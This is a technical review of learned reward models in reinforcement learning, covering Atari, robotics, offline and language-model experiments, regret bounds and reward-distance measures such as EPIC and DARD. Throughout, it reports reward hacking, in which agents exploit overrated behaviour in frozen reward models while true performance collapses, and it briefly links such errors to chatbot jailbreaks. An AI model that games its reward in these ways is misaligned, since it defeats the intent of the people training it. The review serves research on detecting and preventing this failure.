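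Talvitie then designed a training procedure to produce this benefit deliberately. It runs the simulator and the real game side by side with the same actions, and trains the reward model to assign each simulated screen the reward that the real game gave at that step. In the version where the simulator could not draw explosions properly, a reward model trained on real screens still led to poor play. With the new training and a method that makes the simulator more stable, the agent played nearly as well as one planning with a perfect simulator. An agent that practises in the real environment sees no garbled screens, so it would not benefit from a reward model in this way.

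### The wrong rule, the same behaviour

A reward model can also compute something quite different from the true reward without hurting the agent's performance. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained a reward model on the true rewards for an expert agent's moves on a small grid. The agent earns 1 by moving onto a goal block, which appears at random in one of two corners.

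To find out what the reward model had learned, Michaud and colleagues measured how much its output changed with each pixel. Almost all of the effect came from the picture after the move. The true rule also needs the picture before the move, because the agent covers the goal when it arrives. They guessed that the model was using a shortcut, with an output of 0 if a goal block is visible and 1 if none is. Pictures they made by hand supported this. The output was close to 1 when they erased the goal, although the agent had reached nothing, and close to 0 when they drew two goals and put the agent on one of them.

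In the next experiment, agents trained on a grid with goals in both corners. The learned reward was now about 0 on a goal and slightly negative everywhere else, so its values were all wrong. Yet the agents earned almost exactly the same true return as agents trained on the true reward. Reaching a goal still gave the highest reward, which was enough to produce the right behaviour.

Michaud and colleagues still expect the shortcut to fail in other environments. They imagine an object that removes all the goal blocks when the agent reaches it. After that, the learned reward would be 1 at every step while the true reward stayed at 0, so the agent would head straight for the object. They did not run this experiment, but the prediction follows from the rule that the model appears to use.

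The learned-reward agents did not closely match the true-reward agents in Michaud and colleagues' Atari games either. In Breakout, the true-reward agent scored 360.3 and the learned-reward agent 141.9. In Seaquest, the scores were 1,746 and 712. The normalised return was about 0.4 in both games. The Seaquest reward model relied mostly on the score display, which the researchers had left on the screen.

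### Datasets where almost any reward works

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings without interacting with the environment. Researchers can test a reward model by using it to relabel the rewards in those recordings, but Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) found in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* that many standard datasets make this a poor test. They replaced every reward in a dataset with the dataset's average reward, or with zero, and trained agents as usual.

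In the table below, a random policy scores 0 and the agent trained on the true reward scores 100. The learned rewards come from synthetic labels, and all figures are based on averages of three runs.

| Dataset | Learned reward | Average reward everywhere | Zero everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-quality recordings | 94 | 104 | 83 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-quality recordings | 103 | 97 | 95 |
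| Small maze | 94 | 13 | 10 |
| Medium maze | 86 | −16 | −11 |

Agents trained on the learned reward scored 94 on Hopper, a one-legged robot, but agents trained on a constant reward did better. The score of 86 on the medium maze is much stronger evidence that the reward model helped, because agents without a meaningful reward did worse than random there.

The algorithm behind these results imitates recorded actions and gives more weight to those that led to more reward. When every reward is zero, it only imitates. That works well if the recorded behaviour is competent, but the maze recordings are of trips to random places, so imitating them doesn't lead to any particular goal.

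Shin and colleagues also report a robot-arm task in a kitchen where learned rewards did better than the true reward, by 5% or 59% depending on how they chose the comparisons. But training on the true reward produced an average return of only 0.3, the same as training with every reward set to zero, so I would not read much into either percentage.

Some agents trained on meaningless rewards do better than the behaviour in the recordings, so imitation can't be the whole explanation. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents, many of them on rewards that were zero, random or the true reward with its sign reversed. They attribute the effect to pessimism, which means that offline algorithms usually penalise actions that could lead to situations missing from the recordings, because the agent has no data on what would happen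 there. They proved that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm in effect maximises whatever reward it receives, but only among policies that stay within the recorded situations, so the reward hardly matters if all of those policies are good.

Hopper recordings stop when the robot falls, so long recordings are mostly good, and an agent that has to stay within the data must stay upright. HalfCheetah recordings all last 1,000 steps, and agents trained on them with wrong rewards generally did no better than imitation. When recordings come from many different policies, an agent can behave well or badly while staying within the data, so it needs an informative reward to behave well.

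An online agent lacks this protection because it explores situations outside the recorded data. A small return gap on an offline dataset is therefore weak evidence that the same reward model would work online. Li and colleagues recommend training agents on deliberately wrong rewards as a control, to show how much of the performance comes from the data alone.

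## Why does the true return fall short?

Ibarz and colleagues list four reasons why an agent trained on a learned reward may earn less of the true reward, and their 2018 experiments on Atari games include examples of each. The reward model may match the true reward poorly, the agent may fail to maximise the learned reward, some labels may be wrong, or the labeller may want something other than what the game score counts. The worst failures happened when a new agent trained on a finished reward model and found behaviour that the model rated far too highly.

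### Telling the causes apart

Synthetic labels contain no mistakes or conflicting goals, so if an agent trained on them still falls short, the cause is the reward model or the agent.

| Cause | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| The reward model fits badly | Use synthetic labels, and plot learned reward against true reward for the same behaviour |
| The agent fails to maximise the learned reward | See whether the learned return stays low, or try another learning algorithm |
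| Some labels are wrong | Add errors to synthetic labels at the rate at which people make them |
| The labeller wants something else | Compare human labels with synthetic labels that contain as many errors |

Ibarz and colleagues used all the games from the 2017 study except Space Invaders and added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which require a good deal of exploration before a player earns much. Some agents began by imitating recordings of an expert game tester, while others learned from comparisons alone. All of them trained for 50 million steps. Agents on the fullest schedule received 500 labels at the start and 6,300 more during training. Others received 3,400, 1,700 or 1,133 in total. The labelling rate fell during training, reaching about a tenth of its initial level after 45 million steps.

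In some runs, the software also paired each early clip with a clip of the expert and automatically labeled the expert's as better. This added up to 1,000 labels without extra human work. The labels helped in the three exploration games but hurt in Breakout, where the expert had played rather badly.

### Does the reward model fit?

To check how well the learned reward fit the true reward, Ibarz and colleagues added up both rewards for fully trained agents over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps. If the learned reward is the true reward shifted and rescaled, plotting one against the other gives a straight line. Most of the models trained on synthetic labels came reasonably close to this, especially over 1,000 steps. Ibarz and colleagues concluded that a poor fit was not the problem in most games.

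The learned reward matched the true reward less closely over 25 steps than over longer stretches. A model can get the total for a long stretch about right while placing the rewards at slightly wrong moments. Comparisons also convey the size of a reward poorly. In Seaquest, the labels did not show how much more it is worth to collect divers and bring them to the surface than to shoot enemies.

The training loss, another measure of fit, was a poor guide to performance. Every tie adds at least log 2 (0.693) to the loss, so the lowest possible loss depends on how many pairs are ties. In Enduro the loss ended at more than four times this minimum, yet it was the only game in which the agents beat the human expert in every condition. Points in Enduro accumulate continuously with speed, so two nearly identical clips can differ by a single point and still get a definite label. The model did not capture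 these tiny differences, but it learned that crashes are costly, which was enough for the agents to perform well. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye the loss was fairly close to the minimum, but both models later failed badly with new agents.

### Can the agent maximise the learned reward?

In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents trained from comparisons alone made no progress. In Hero, extra labels helped only if the agent also had demonstrations. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, was enough to improve performance significantly.

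An apparent failure of the agent can also involve the reward model, because the two networks depend on each other. An agent that never reaches a reward produces pairs of clips in which nothing happens, so most of the labels are ties and the reward model learns little from them. Demonstrations help both networks.

A change of algorithm also affects the result. Christiano and colleagues had used A3C, which adjusts the policy directly, whereas Ibarz and colleagues used DQN, which estimates the value of each action. Without demonstrations, they scored as follows:

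| Game | DQN, 6,800 labels | A3C, 5,500 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| Breakout | 100 | 20 |
| Enduro | 1,600 | 0 |
| Pong | 19 | 20 |
| Q\*bert | 5,800 | 13,000 |
| Seaquest | 1,000 | 1,200 |

Neither algorithm did better in every game, and the differences in four of the games are far too large to be explained by the extra labels. These differences don't completely isolate the agent's effect, because each agent also produced the clips used to train its own reward model.

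A reward model can also be accurate but hard to learn from. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) compared reward models for training language models. Variation in a reward model's scores across the starting policy's answers predicted how fast the learned reward rose during training, but accuracy alone did not. If a reward model ranks every answer correctly but gives them all nearly the same score, the agent gets little signal to learn from.

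### Wrong labels and different goals

Ibarz and colleagues hired contractors with no reinforcement learning experience to label clips in all nine games. The contractors' labels worked about as well as synthetic ones in most games, better in Beamrider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

The contractors made mistakes on 5–10% of the pairs. When Ibarz and colleagues added errors to synthetic labels at that rate, the errors made little difference in most games but significantly hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge. Random mistakes therefore account for part of the loss in that game, but probably not for the losses in Breakout and Pong.

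In those two games, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agents learned to sometimes drop the ball because the restart offered an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors marked down clips in which the character died, although the game's score does not penalize death, and the agent became passive. The contractors also tended to favour clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. They presumably meant to help, but this trapped agents in repetitive behaviour that made no progress.

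Some differences between human and synthetic labels did no harm. In Q\*bert, the player earns points by covering tiles. Over short stretches, the reward model trained on human labels couldn't distinguish covering one tile from covering two, but it still tracked the score well over 1,000 steps.

However, the comparison between people and synthetic labels isn't entirely clean, and some of the apparent difference in goals may be due to delay or luck. Synthetic labels arrived every 100,000 steps, while people labelled clips about every six hours, or once per 1.2 million steps, so a bad habit could last much longer before anyone marked it down. The plots of learned against true reward also favour the synthetic labels, because those models also had the automatic expert labels and came from the most successful run, whereas there was only one human run per game.

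### Freezing a successful reward model

In their central experiment, Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from the most successful run in each game, after it had received the full schedule of labels, and froze it. They then trained a new agent on it from scratch and compared the agent's game score with the scores from the usual training.

The new agent did not do significantly better than the first in any game, even though its reward model had already learned everything the first agent's had to learn during training. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse, and its learned return rose dramatically while its game score collapsed.

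The labels were synthetic, so human mistakes and human goals can't explain these collapses. The agents maximised the learned reward very well, so poor optimisation can't explain them either. This leaves the reward model, even though the one for Montezuma's Revenge had matched the true reward well in the plots. Those plots covered only the behaviour of the agent that had trained alongside the model, so the model could still have fit poorly on what a different agent might do.

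Ibarz and colleagues attribute the failures partly to badly timed rewards. An agent may be able to collect these rewards repeatedly without finishing the task, as in the bicycle example.

With an online reward model, the game score sometimes dropped temporarily as the learned return rose, especially when the labels contained errors. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only with frozen reward models, and concluded that continued labelling was effective at preventing it in Atari games. That is a fair reading of their results, although most of the evidence comes from synthetic labels that were always correct and prompt.

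### How the agent finds the errors

The collapse doesn't require an unusually bad reward model. It follows from the way the agent and the model interact:

1. The agent's early behaviour supplies the first clips, and the labels make the reward model fairly accurate on behaviour of that kind.
2. As the agent improves, it reaches situations that those clips don't cover. No label constrains the learned reward there, so some of the model's guesses are too high and others too low.
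3. The agent turns away from behaviour that the model underrates and repeats behaviour that it overrates. The errors in what the agent ends up doing are therefore mostly positive, even if the model's errors average out to zero.
4. If labelling continues, the overrated behaviour soon appears in new clips. The labeller prefers other clips to it, the model lowers its reward, and the agent moves on. If the model is frozen, the agent only gets better at exploiting the error.

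Suppose ten behaviours are all worth the same, and the reward model's errors follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point. The behaviour with the highest learned reward will be overrated by about 1.5 points on average. With a thousand behaviours, this rises to about 3.2 points, so a more thorough search leads to larger errors even when the reward model stays the same.

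*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes the same problem in language models. Training changes which answers the model writes, and the new answers may be rare or absent in the comparisons used to fit the reward model. A close fit to those comparisons is therefore weak evidence that the reward model scores the new answers accurately.

Continued labelling probably corrects overrated behaviour better than underrated behaviour. An agent that avoids a good behaviour because the reward model underrates it will seldom produce clips of it for people to label.

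In one of their 2017 tests, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training. The reward model captured only part of the true reward, and maximising that part sometimes led to bizarre behaviour. Some Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but never learned to score them, so they played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. They probably never learned to score because agents lose many points and win very few early in training, so clips from that stage provide plenty of evidence that missing the ball is bad but little about winning points.

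Ibarz and colleagues trained their frozen reward models on much more than this, including the play of a successful agent. The models still failed, so a long and successful training run doesn't guarantee enough variety in the labels.

### Reward models that can't train a beginner

When an agent trains alongside its reward model, the model only has to guide the agent well at its current skill level. A new agent that trains on the finished model needs that same network to guide it well all the way from beginner to expert.

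This may be what went wrong in McKinney and colleagues' HalfCheetah experiment, where new agents got worse as the original agent practised more. The original agents practised for 1 million to 8 million steps in total, with 2,000 comparisons in every case. For each amount of practice, McKinney and colleagues trained ten reward models, then five new agents on each.

The labelled clips fit this explanation. After 8 million steps of practice, most of them showed a robot that ran well, while after 1 million steps they covered the range from bad to good more evenly. McKinney and colleagues think that the reward models from the 8-million-step runs had in effect overfitted to good running and gave poor guidance to a robot that could barely move. They didn't test this directly, which they could have done by adding clips of clumsy running and checking whether the new agents recovered.

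The failure is easier to see in their second environment, a 20-by-20 grid with a wall across the middle. The agent earns reward for staying in the inside half and can leave through a narrow gap. The original agents mostly stayed inside, so few of the reward model's training clips came from outside. A single network sometimes assigned higher rewards to unlabelled cells than to any cell inside. Some of the new agents did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, with returns close to zero.

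Averaging five reward networks solved the problem in this grid. Each network overrates different cells, so the average has lower peaks. With the averaged reward, every new agent did at least as well as the agent that had trained alongside the reward model. The original agents performed about the same with one network or five, so the difference would not have been visible from evaluating them alone. The grid is small enough to calculate a near-optimal policy for the learned reward directly, so poor learning by the new agents can't explain the bad results.

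Ibarz and colleagues used a single reward network, whereas Christiano and colleagues averaged three. Using only one may have made the frozen Atari reward models easier to exploit, though nobody has shown that averaging would have prevented those collapses.

More practice by the original agent doesn't always make new agents perform worse. In a smaller grid with one goal, McKinney and colleagues found no significant decline. They also point out that the true reward in HalfCheetah is very simple, and that the failures in Atari may have a different cause.

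If all one needs is an agent that works in its training environment, one can keep the agent and discard the reward model. But a learned reward that works for only one agent can't be reused later with a better algorithm, and it's questionable whether the method that produced it has really learned a reward at all.

### Asking about behaviour before it happens

If the trouble comes from situations nobody has labelled, one remedy is to label them before the agent gets there. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, proposed a method called ReQueST that does this with a simulator. The simulator, which usually learns from random exploration, invents behaviour for a person to judge as good, unsafe or neutral. To pick a useful example, the method searches for the imagined trajectory τ that maximises

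$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

where *p*(τ) is the simulator's estimate of how likely the trajectory is and λ controls how realistic the example has to be. *J* measures how useful a label would be, and the method alternates between four versions of it:

- high disagreement among several reward networks, which marks behaviour the model is unsure about;
- high predicted reward, which brings out behaviour that the model may overrate;
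- low predicted reward, which supplies examples of unsafe behaviour;
- distance from everything labelled so far.

A deliberate search for high predicted reward finds behavior that the reward model overrates, as a reward-hacking agent does by accident, but a person sees the result before any agent acts on it.

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on a simple map with a goal and a trap. The agent started near the goal during training but near the trap in the test, and the trap had rarely appeared in the data from ordinary labelling. Agents trained on labels of real behaviour never succeeded in the test, and 75% of their attempts ended in the trap. The ReQueST agent always avoided it. One early query also revealed an error of the kind described above. The first demonstrations had moved up and to the right towards the goal, so the model predicted high rewards for continuing past it, until the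 simulated user labelled those places as neutral.

However, the test strongly favoured ReQueST. Reddy and colleagues built the rules of movement into the simulator and let the method query any point on the map, including places the other agents could hardly reach during training. A simpler method that queried random points on the map also learned, but more slowly. Leaving out the queries with high disagreement hurt performance on the map, but leaving out those with high predicted reward did not. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from being able to query the trap at all.

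ReQueST also did better in a car-racing game where training and test started the same way, mainly because ordinary driving produced too few examples of leaving the road. On the map, when the agent started from its usual place, ReQueST did no better than labelling real behaviour and sometimes did worse. Labelling hypothetical behaviour is useful if the agent will meet situations that its training leaves out. Otherwise it uses labels on behaviour that may never occur. All of these results come from experiments with simulated users and three runs per condition.

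### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Most recent tests of frozen reward models use language models, where the answer takes the place of the agent's behaviour. In an example from *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers that contained apologies. The language model kept apologising because apologies raised its score, and training collapsed.

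*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared frozen and online reward models on mathematics problems, where a rule can check the final answer. Training with a frozen reward model lowered a small language model's average accuracy from 54.93% to 38.91%, while training with a reward model that was updated along the way raised it to 58.02%. This agrees with the Atari result, but the updates depended on the rule. Each one trained the reward model to prefer an answer that the rule had accepted over a version that another language model had deliberately made wrong. The online reward model's accuracy was only about half a percentage point higher than the 57.48% reached by training on the rule alone.

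New labels may not always be needed to reduce the shortfall. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) kept the original comparisons and periodically retrained the reward model on them, giving more weight to answers that the current language model had become more likely to write. This significantly improved results in summarisation and chat. The improvement suggests that part of the shortfall comes from fitting the reward model too closely to answers the language model has become less likely to write, and not only from missing data. Reweighting can't help with answers unlike any in the original comparisons.

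The amount of initial data can also matter. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), when a reward model was trained on 10,000 recorded attempts at a task, the learned reward kept rising while the success rate peaked and then fell. The paper attributes this reward hacking to too few recordings.

Outside language models, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) started from a human-written reward and learned a correction from synthetic comparisons in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. When the reward ranked two trajectories in the wrong order, they favoured lowering the reward of the worse one over raising the reward of the better one. This targets overrated behaviour, which agents seek out. They also repeated McKinney and colleagues' test. Most of the repaired rewards could train new agents, but in a simulated blood-glucose task the new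 agents got worse with longer training.

An average over a few runs can easily hide the harm from freezing a reward model. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) froze reward models after initial training while the agents continued to learn. In one environment, a single run's predicted return was far above anything achievable while its true performance collapsed. The other runs avoided this failure, so the average loss was small and not statistically significant.

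## Does an accurate reward model guarantee a good agent?

If a reward model is accurate in every situation the agent could reach, the agent's regret has to be small. Low average error on a dataset gives much weaker assurance, because the agent may spend all its time in situations where the model is wrong. Researchers have tried to predict an agent's performance by comparing the learned reward with the true one before training the agent, with mixed success.

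### When every error is small

Suppose the learned reward is within *e* of the true reward for every action in every state. Write V(π) for the expected discounted true return of a policy π, and V̂(π) for its expected discounted learned return. The two rewards differ by at most *e* at each step, and later steps count for less, so

$$|\hat V(\pi) - V(\pi)| \le e + \gamma e + \gamma^2 e + \dots = \frac{e}{1-\gamma}$$

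This is one part of the simulation lemma, a standard result about agents that rely on an inaccurate model of their environment. Lobel and Parr (2024) show how a bound on regret follows in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. Let π\* be the best policy under the true reward and π̂ the best policy under the learned reward.

1. The true return of π\* is at most e/(1−γ) above its learned return.
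2. The learned return of π\* is no higher than that of π̂, because π̂ is the best policy under the learned reward.
3. The learned return of π̂ is at most e/(1−γ) above its true return.

Together these steps give

$$V(\pi^*) - V(\hat\pi) \le \frac{2e}{1-\gamma}$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the largest possible return is 100. The bound on regret is 2 for an error of 0.01 and 20 for an error of 0.1. For an error of 0.5 it is 100, which every policy satisfies.

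The bound can't be improved without further assumptions. For example, suppose an agent can repeat either of two activities forever, one with a reward of 0.51 per step and the other with 0.49. If the reward model predicts 0.50 for both, every error is 0.01, but the agent has no reason to prefer the better activity. If it chooses the worse one, it loses 0.02 per step, which adds up to a discounted regret of exactly 2.

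Real agents rarely find the best policy for the learned reward. If an agent's return under that reward is *d* below the best achievable, its regret can be larger by *d*.

Large errors, however, can be harmless. Adding 5 to every reward makes *e* equal to 5 and the bound useless, but the best policy stays the same. In Michaud and colleagues' grid with two goals, the learned reward was wrong everywhere and the agents still behaved correctly. A small *e* is therefore sufficient for low regret but not necessary.

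### When only the average error is small

In practice, nobody can check a reward model in every state. Its test error is an average over a dataset, so it can be low even when the model has a large error in a rare state.

Suppose one state makes up 0.1% of the data. Its true reward is 0, but the reward model gives it 10. This error adds only 0.01 to the average. If the agent can stay in that state, however, its learned return there is 1,000, while no behaviour elsewhere can have a learned return above 100 (assuming the model is right everywhere else). The agent would give up as many as 229 steps of perfect reward to get there, and would then earn nothing. (Clipping the learned reward at 1 would shrink the error tenfold, but the state could still look as good as any other.)

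The important quantity is how much more often the policy visits a situation than the data does. Let ē be the average error on the data, and let C(π) be the largest ratio between the share of (discounted) time that π spends on any state and action and that pair's share of the data. Then

$$|\hat V(\pi) - V(\pi)| \le C(\pi)\,\frac{\bar e}{1-\gamma}$$

In the example, a policy that stays in the rare state visits it 1,000 times as often as it appears in the data. The formula gives 1,000 × 0.01 / 0.01 = 1,000, which is exactly how far the learned return exceeds the true one.

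Recent theory on language models uses various versions of this coverage factor. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) defines it for a policy that gives one fixed answer to each prompt, as the average of 1 divided by the probability that the starting model would write that answer. An answer the starting model writes once in a thousand attempts has a factor of 1,000. It also compares two ways of choosing a policy. If the agent simply maximises the learned reward, the data must cover every answer that some plausible reward model could rank first. A pessimistic agent, which marks down answers it has little evidence about, only needs data that cover the best answer, but it is harder to implement.

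*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) says that its own coverage factor amplifies the reward model's training error. According to *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026), the error on the labelled answers shrinks as labels accumulate, but the coverage factor can be arbitrarily large. The latter paper therefore focuses on choosing which answers to label to keep the coverage factor small.

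### Can the average error be small enough?

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, worked out when a low average error guarantees low regret. They measure error as a fraction of the range of the true reward, and regret as a fraction of the difference between the best and worst policies' returns. For a chosen error ε and regret L, a data distribution is safe if every reward model with an average error of at most ε leads to regret below L.

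Their positive result requires the data to give some probability to every action in every state. For any L above 0, there is then an error small enough to make the distribution safe. Lukas Fluri gives a sufficient condition in a summary on the forum LessWrong:

$$\varepsilon < \frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt 2}\cdot\frac{\text{range of returns}}{\text{range of rewards}}\cdot D_{\min}\cdot L$$

Here D_min is the probability of the rarest combination of state and action in the data. The range of returns is at most 1/(1−γ) times the range of rewards, so ε has to be below 0.71 × D_min × L even in the most favourable case. If a small environment has a million combinations of state and action, all equally common in the data, and the tolerated regret is 10%, the average error has to be below about 0.00000007 of the reward range. The condition can't be relaxed much, since Fluri and colleagues prove that it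 is tight up to a factor of √2.

The negative result fixes the error in advance. A distribution is unsafe if some policy has a regret of at least L and the data give a total probability below ε to everything that policy does. The proof is a construction:

1. Take such a bad policy and list every state and action it visits.
2. Build a reward model that equals the true reward everywhere else and gives the maximum reward for everything on the list.
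3. The average error is below ε, because the list makes up less than ε of the data and no error exceeds the reward range.
4. The bad policy now earns the maximum at every step, so no policy has a higher learned return.

The learned reward in this construction never exceeds the true maximum, so an upper limit on the learned reward doesn't prevent the failure.

Fluri's summary illustrates this with a chatbot whose reward model has learned to penalise harmful answers. Some styles of harmful answer will be almost absent from the data, such as one with a cat emoji in place of every space. A reward model can rate that style highly without noticeably raising its average error, and training may then steer the chatbot towards it.

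No dataset is safe if there are enough bad policies that share no state-action pairs. For example, if ε is 0.01 and there are 100 such policies, at least one of them accounts for at most 1% of the data, however the experimenter distributes the labels.

### Does staying close to the starting model help?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to train chatbots on a learned reward, usually includes a KL penalty, which reduces the reward as the policy's output distribution moves away from the starting model's. Fluri and colleagues prove that, with penalties of this kind, an accurate reward model guarantees a good agent under some conditions but not others.

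A sufficiently small average error does guarantee that the trained policy has lower regret than the starting policy, provided that the data cover every state and action and the starting policy isn't already the best one once the penalty is included. The improvement may be small.

For their negative result, they consider comparisons between answers written by the starting model. The data are unsafe if every prompt has at least one bad answer that the starting model is sufficiently unlikely to write. Fluri expects real language models to meet this condition because they assign most of their probability to a tiny fraction of the possible answers.

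A small calculation shows why the penalty doesn't prevent this. With a penalty of weight λ, the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(learned reward/λ), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose λ is 0.1 and all ordinary answers to a prompt have a learned reward of 0. One bad answer has a true reward of −1, but the reward model gives it 2. The starting model writes this answer once in a million attempts, so the error of 3 adds only three millionths to the reward model's average error. But the best policy multiplies the answer's probability by e^20, or about 485 million, before rescaling, and ends up giving the bad answer 99.8% of the time.

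A rarer answer would need a higher learned reward to overcome the penalty, but the required reward grows slowly. If the answer were a thousand times rarer, it would need only 0.69 more reward, while its weight in the average error would be a thousand times smaller.

### How much do worst-case results say about ordinary training?

These theorems show that a bad reward model with a low average error can exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. A network that has learned to penalise harmful answers in several languages may well also penalise harmful answers that contain cat emojis, and the theorems don't account for this. Fluri acknowledges that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and that nobody yet knows how many of the errors seen in practice come from this mechanism. He offers it as a possible explanation for jailbreaks (prompts that get a chatbot to ignore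 its safety training), but the proofs don't test that explanation.

The theorems also assume that the agent finds the best policy for the learned reward. An agent that explores little, or stops training early, may never find the overrated behaviour.

Still, the failure occurs without anyone constructing it, as it did with Ibarz and colleagues' frozen reward models. In McKinney and colleagues' grid, averaging several networks prevented it, so how a model fills gaps in the data can matter as much as the gaps themselves.

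Fluri and colleagues also give a set of linear inequalities for the case without a penalty. A data distribution is safe if and only if it satisfies them. But they depend on the true reward and on which policies are bad, so they are only practical in toy examples.

### Comparing two rewards directly

Evaluating a reward model by training an agent on it takes a lot of computation, and a poor result may be due to the learning algorithm instead of the reward model. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) proposed Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), a distance between two reward models that can be computed without training an agent.

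Subtracting one reward from the other would not work, because a change of scale or a potential-based shaping term can make two rewards look very different without changing the best policy. EPIC first removes the shaping from each reward R. Let M(*s*) be the average reward for leaving state *s* with a random action and landing in a random state, and let M̄ be the average of M over randomly drawn states. The adjusted reward is

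$$R_{\text{adjusted}}(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') - M(s) + \gamma M(s') - \gamma \bar M$$

If shaping gives state *s* a higher potential, every step out of *s* loses the same amount of reward. Subtracting the average reward for leaving *s* cancels that loss, and the term for *s′* cancels the corresponding gain. The last term removes any constant added to the reward.

EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of steps and converts it to the distance √((1−ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only in scale and shaping, 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

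Gleave and colleagues also proved a bound on regret:

$$\text{regret} \le \frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\text{EPIC}}$$

‖R‖₂ measures the overall size of the true reward, and K is another coverage factor. The sample must give every step at least 1/K of the probability that the best policy for either reward gives it at any time. The bound is loose: if rewards lie between 0 and 1, K = 1, and ‖R‖₂ = 0.5, it already allows the largest possible regret at a distance of 0.125.

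The measured distances were more informative than this bound. In PointMaze, a simulated ball must move around a wall to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues trained reward models in several ways, measured each one's EPIC distance from the true reward, and trained agents in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. The returns are averages of nine runs, and values closer to zero are better.

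| Reward used for training | EPIC, random actions | EPIC, random and expert actions | Return, original maze | Return, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from labelled rewards | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Learned from expert behaviour (states only) | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
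| Learned from expert behaviour (states and actions) | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Apart from Mirage, rewards with small EPIC distances trained good agents and those with large distances trained bad ones. The agents trained alongside the two rewards learned from expert behaviour scored well, at −5.4 and −5.1. Those scores did not predict how new agents would do with the same rewards, whereas the EPIC distances did.

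Gleave and colleagues designed the Mirage reward so that EPIC would miss its error. Mirage equals the true reward except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Random actions seldom reach that spot, so the EPIC distance measured on them was only 0.017. This was lower than for any learned reward, but agents trained on Mirage failed. The distance rose to 0.397 on a mixture of random and expert behaviour, which reached the spot more often. EPIC can therefore miss the same rare errors as an ordinary test set.

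### Impossible steps

EPIC has another weakness when the reward is a trained network. It draws the random next state independently of the starting state, so it evaluates the reward on impossible steps, such as a robot jumping across the room. The network was never trained on such steps, so its output for them is arbitrary.

*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) proposed DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance) to avoid this. DARD keeps the structure of the EPIC formula but draws each next state from a model of the environment's dynamics. One term still involves slightly unrealistic steps, though they are much closer to possible ones than EPIC's.

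They tested both distances on Bouncing Balls, where an agent has to reach a goal without hitting moving balls, and on Reacher, a simulated robot arm. The distances below use steps from random actions, and all figures are averages of five runs.

| Task | Reward used for training | DARD | EPIC | Episode return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing Balls | True reward | 0 | 0 | 9.6 |
| Bouncing Balls | Shaped true reward, with noise on impossible steps | 0 | 0.642 | 12.2 |
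| Bouncing Balls | Learned from labelled rewards | 0.028 | 0.690 | 12.0 |
| Bouncing Balls | Learned from comparisons | 0.110 | 0.697 | 10.8 |
| Reacher | True reward | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Reacher | Shaped true reward, with noise on impossible steps | 0 | 0.529 | 83.4 |
| Reacher | Learned from labelled rewards | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
| Reacher | Learned from comparisons | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

In Bouncing Balls, EPIC placed the reward model learned from labelled rewards almost as far from the true reward as an unrelated reward, although the agent trained on that model performed well. The impossible steps caused this large distance. When Wulfe and colleagues included such steps in the model's training, its EPIC distance fell from 0.690 to 0.014 and the agent's return hardly changed. In Reacher, EPIC ranked the two learned rewards in the wrong order, while DARD ranked them correctly in both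 tasks. DARD's ranking also stayed correct when the steps came from an expert policy and when a trained network replaced the hand-built model of the environment.

That is modest evidence, because it involves only two ordinary learned rewards in each of two tasks. The DARD distance was also a poor guide to the size of the loss. In Reacher, the return was 82.3 at a distance of 0.050 but only 32.8 at 0.064. In Bouncing Balls, an agent trained on a learned reward with a distance of 0.110 earned a higher return than the agent trained on the true reward. Wulfe and colleagues suggest that learned rewards can do better than the true reward because the researchers had fitted them to a shaped version of it.

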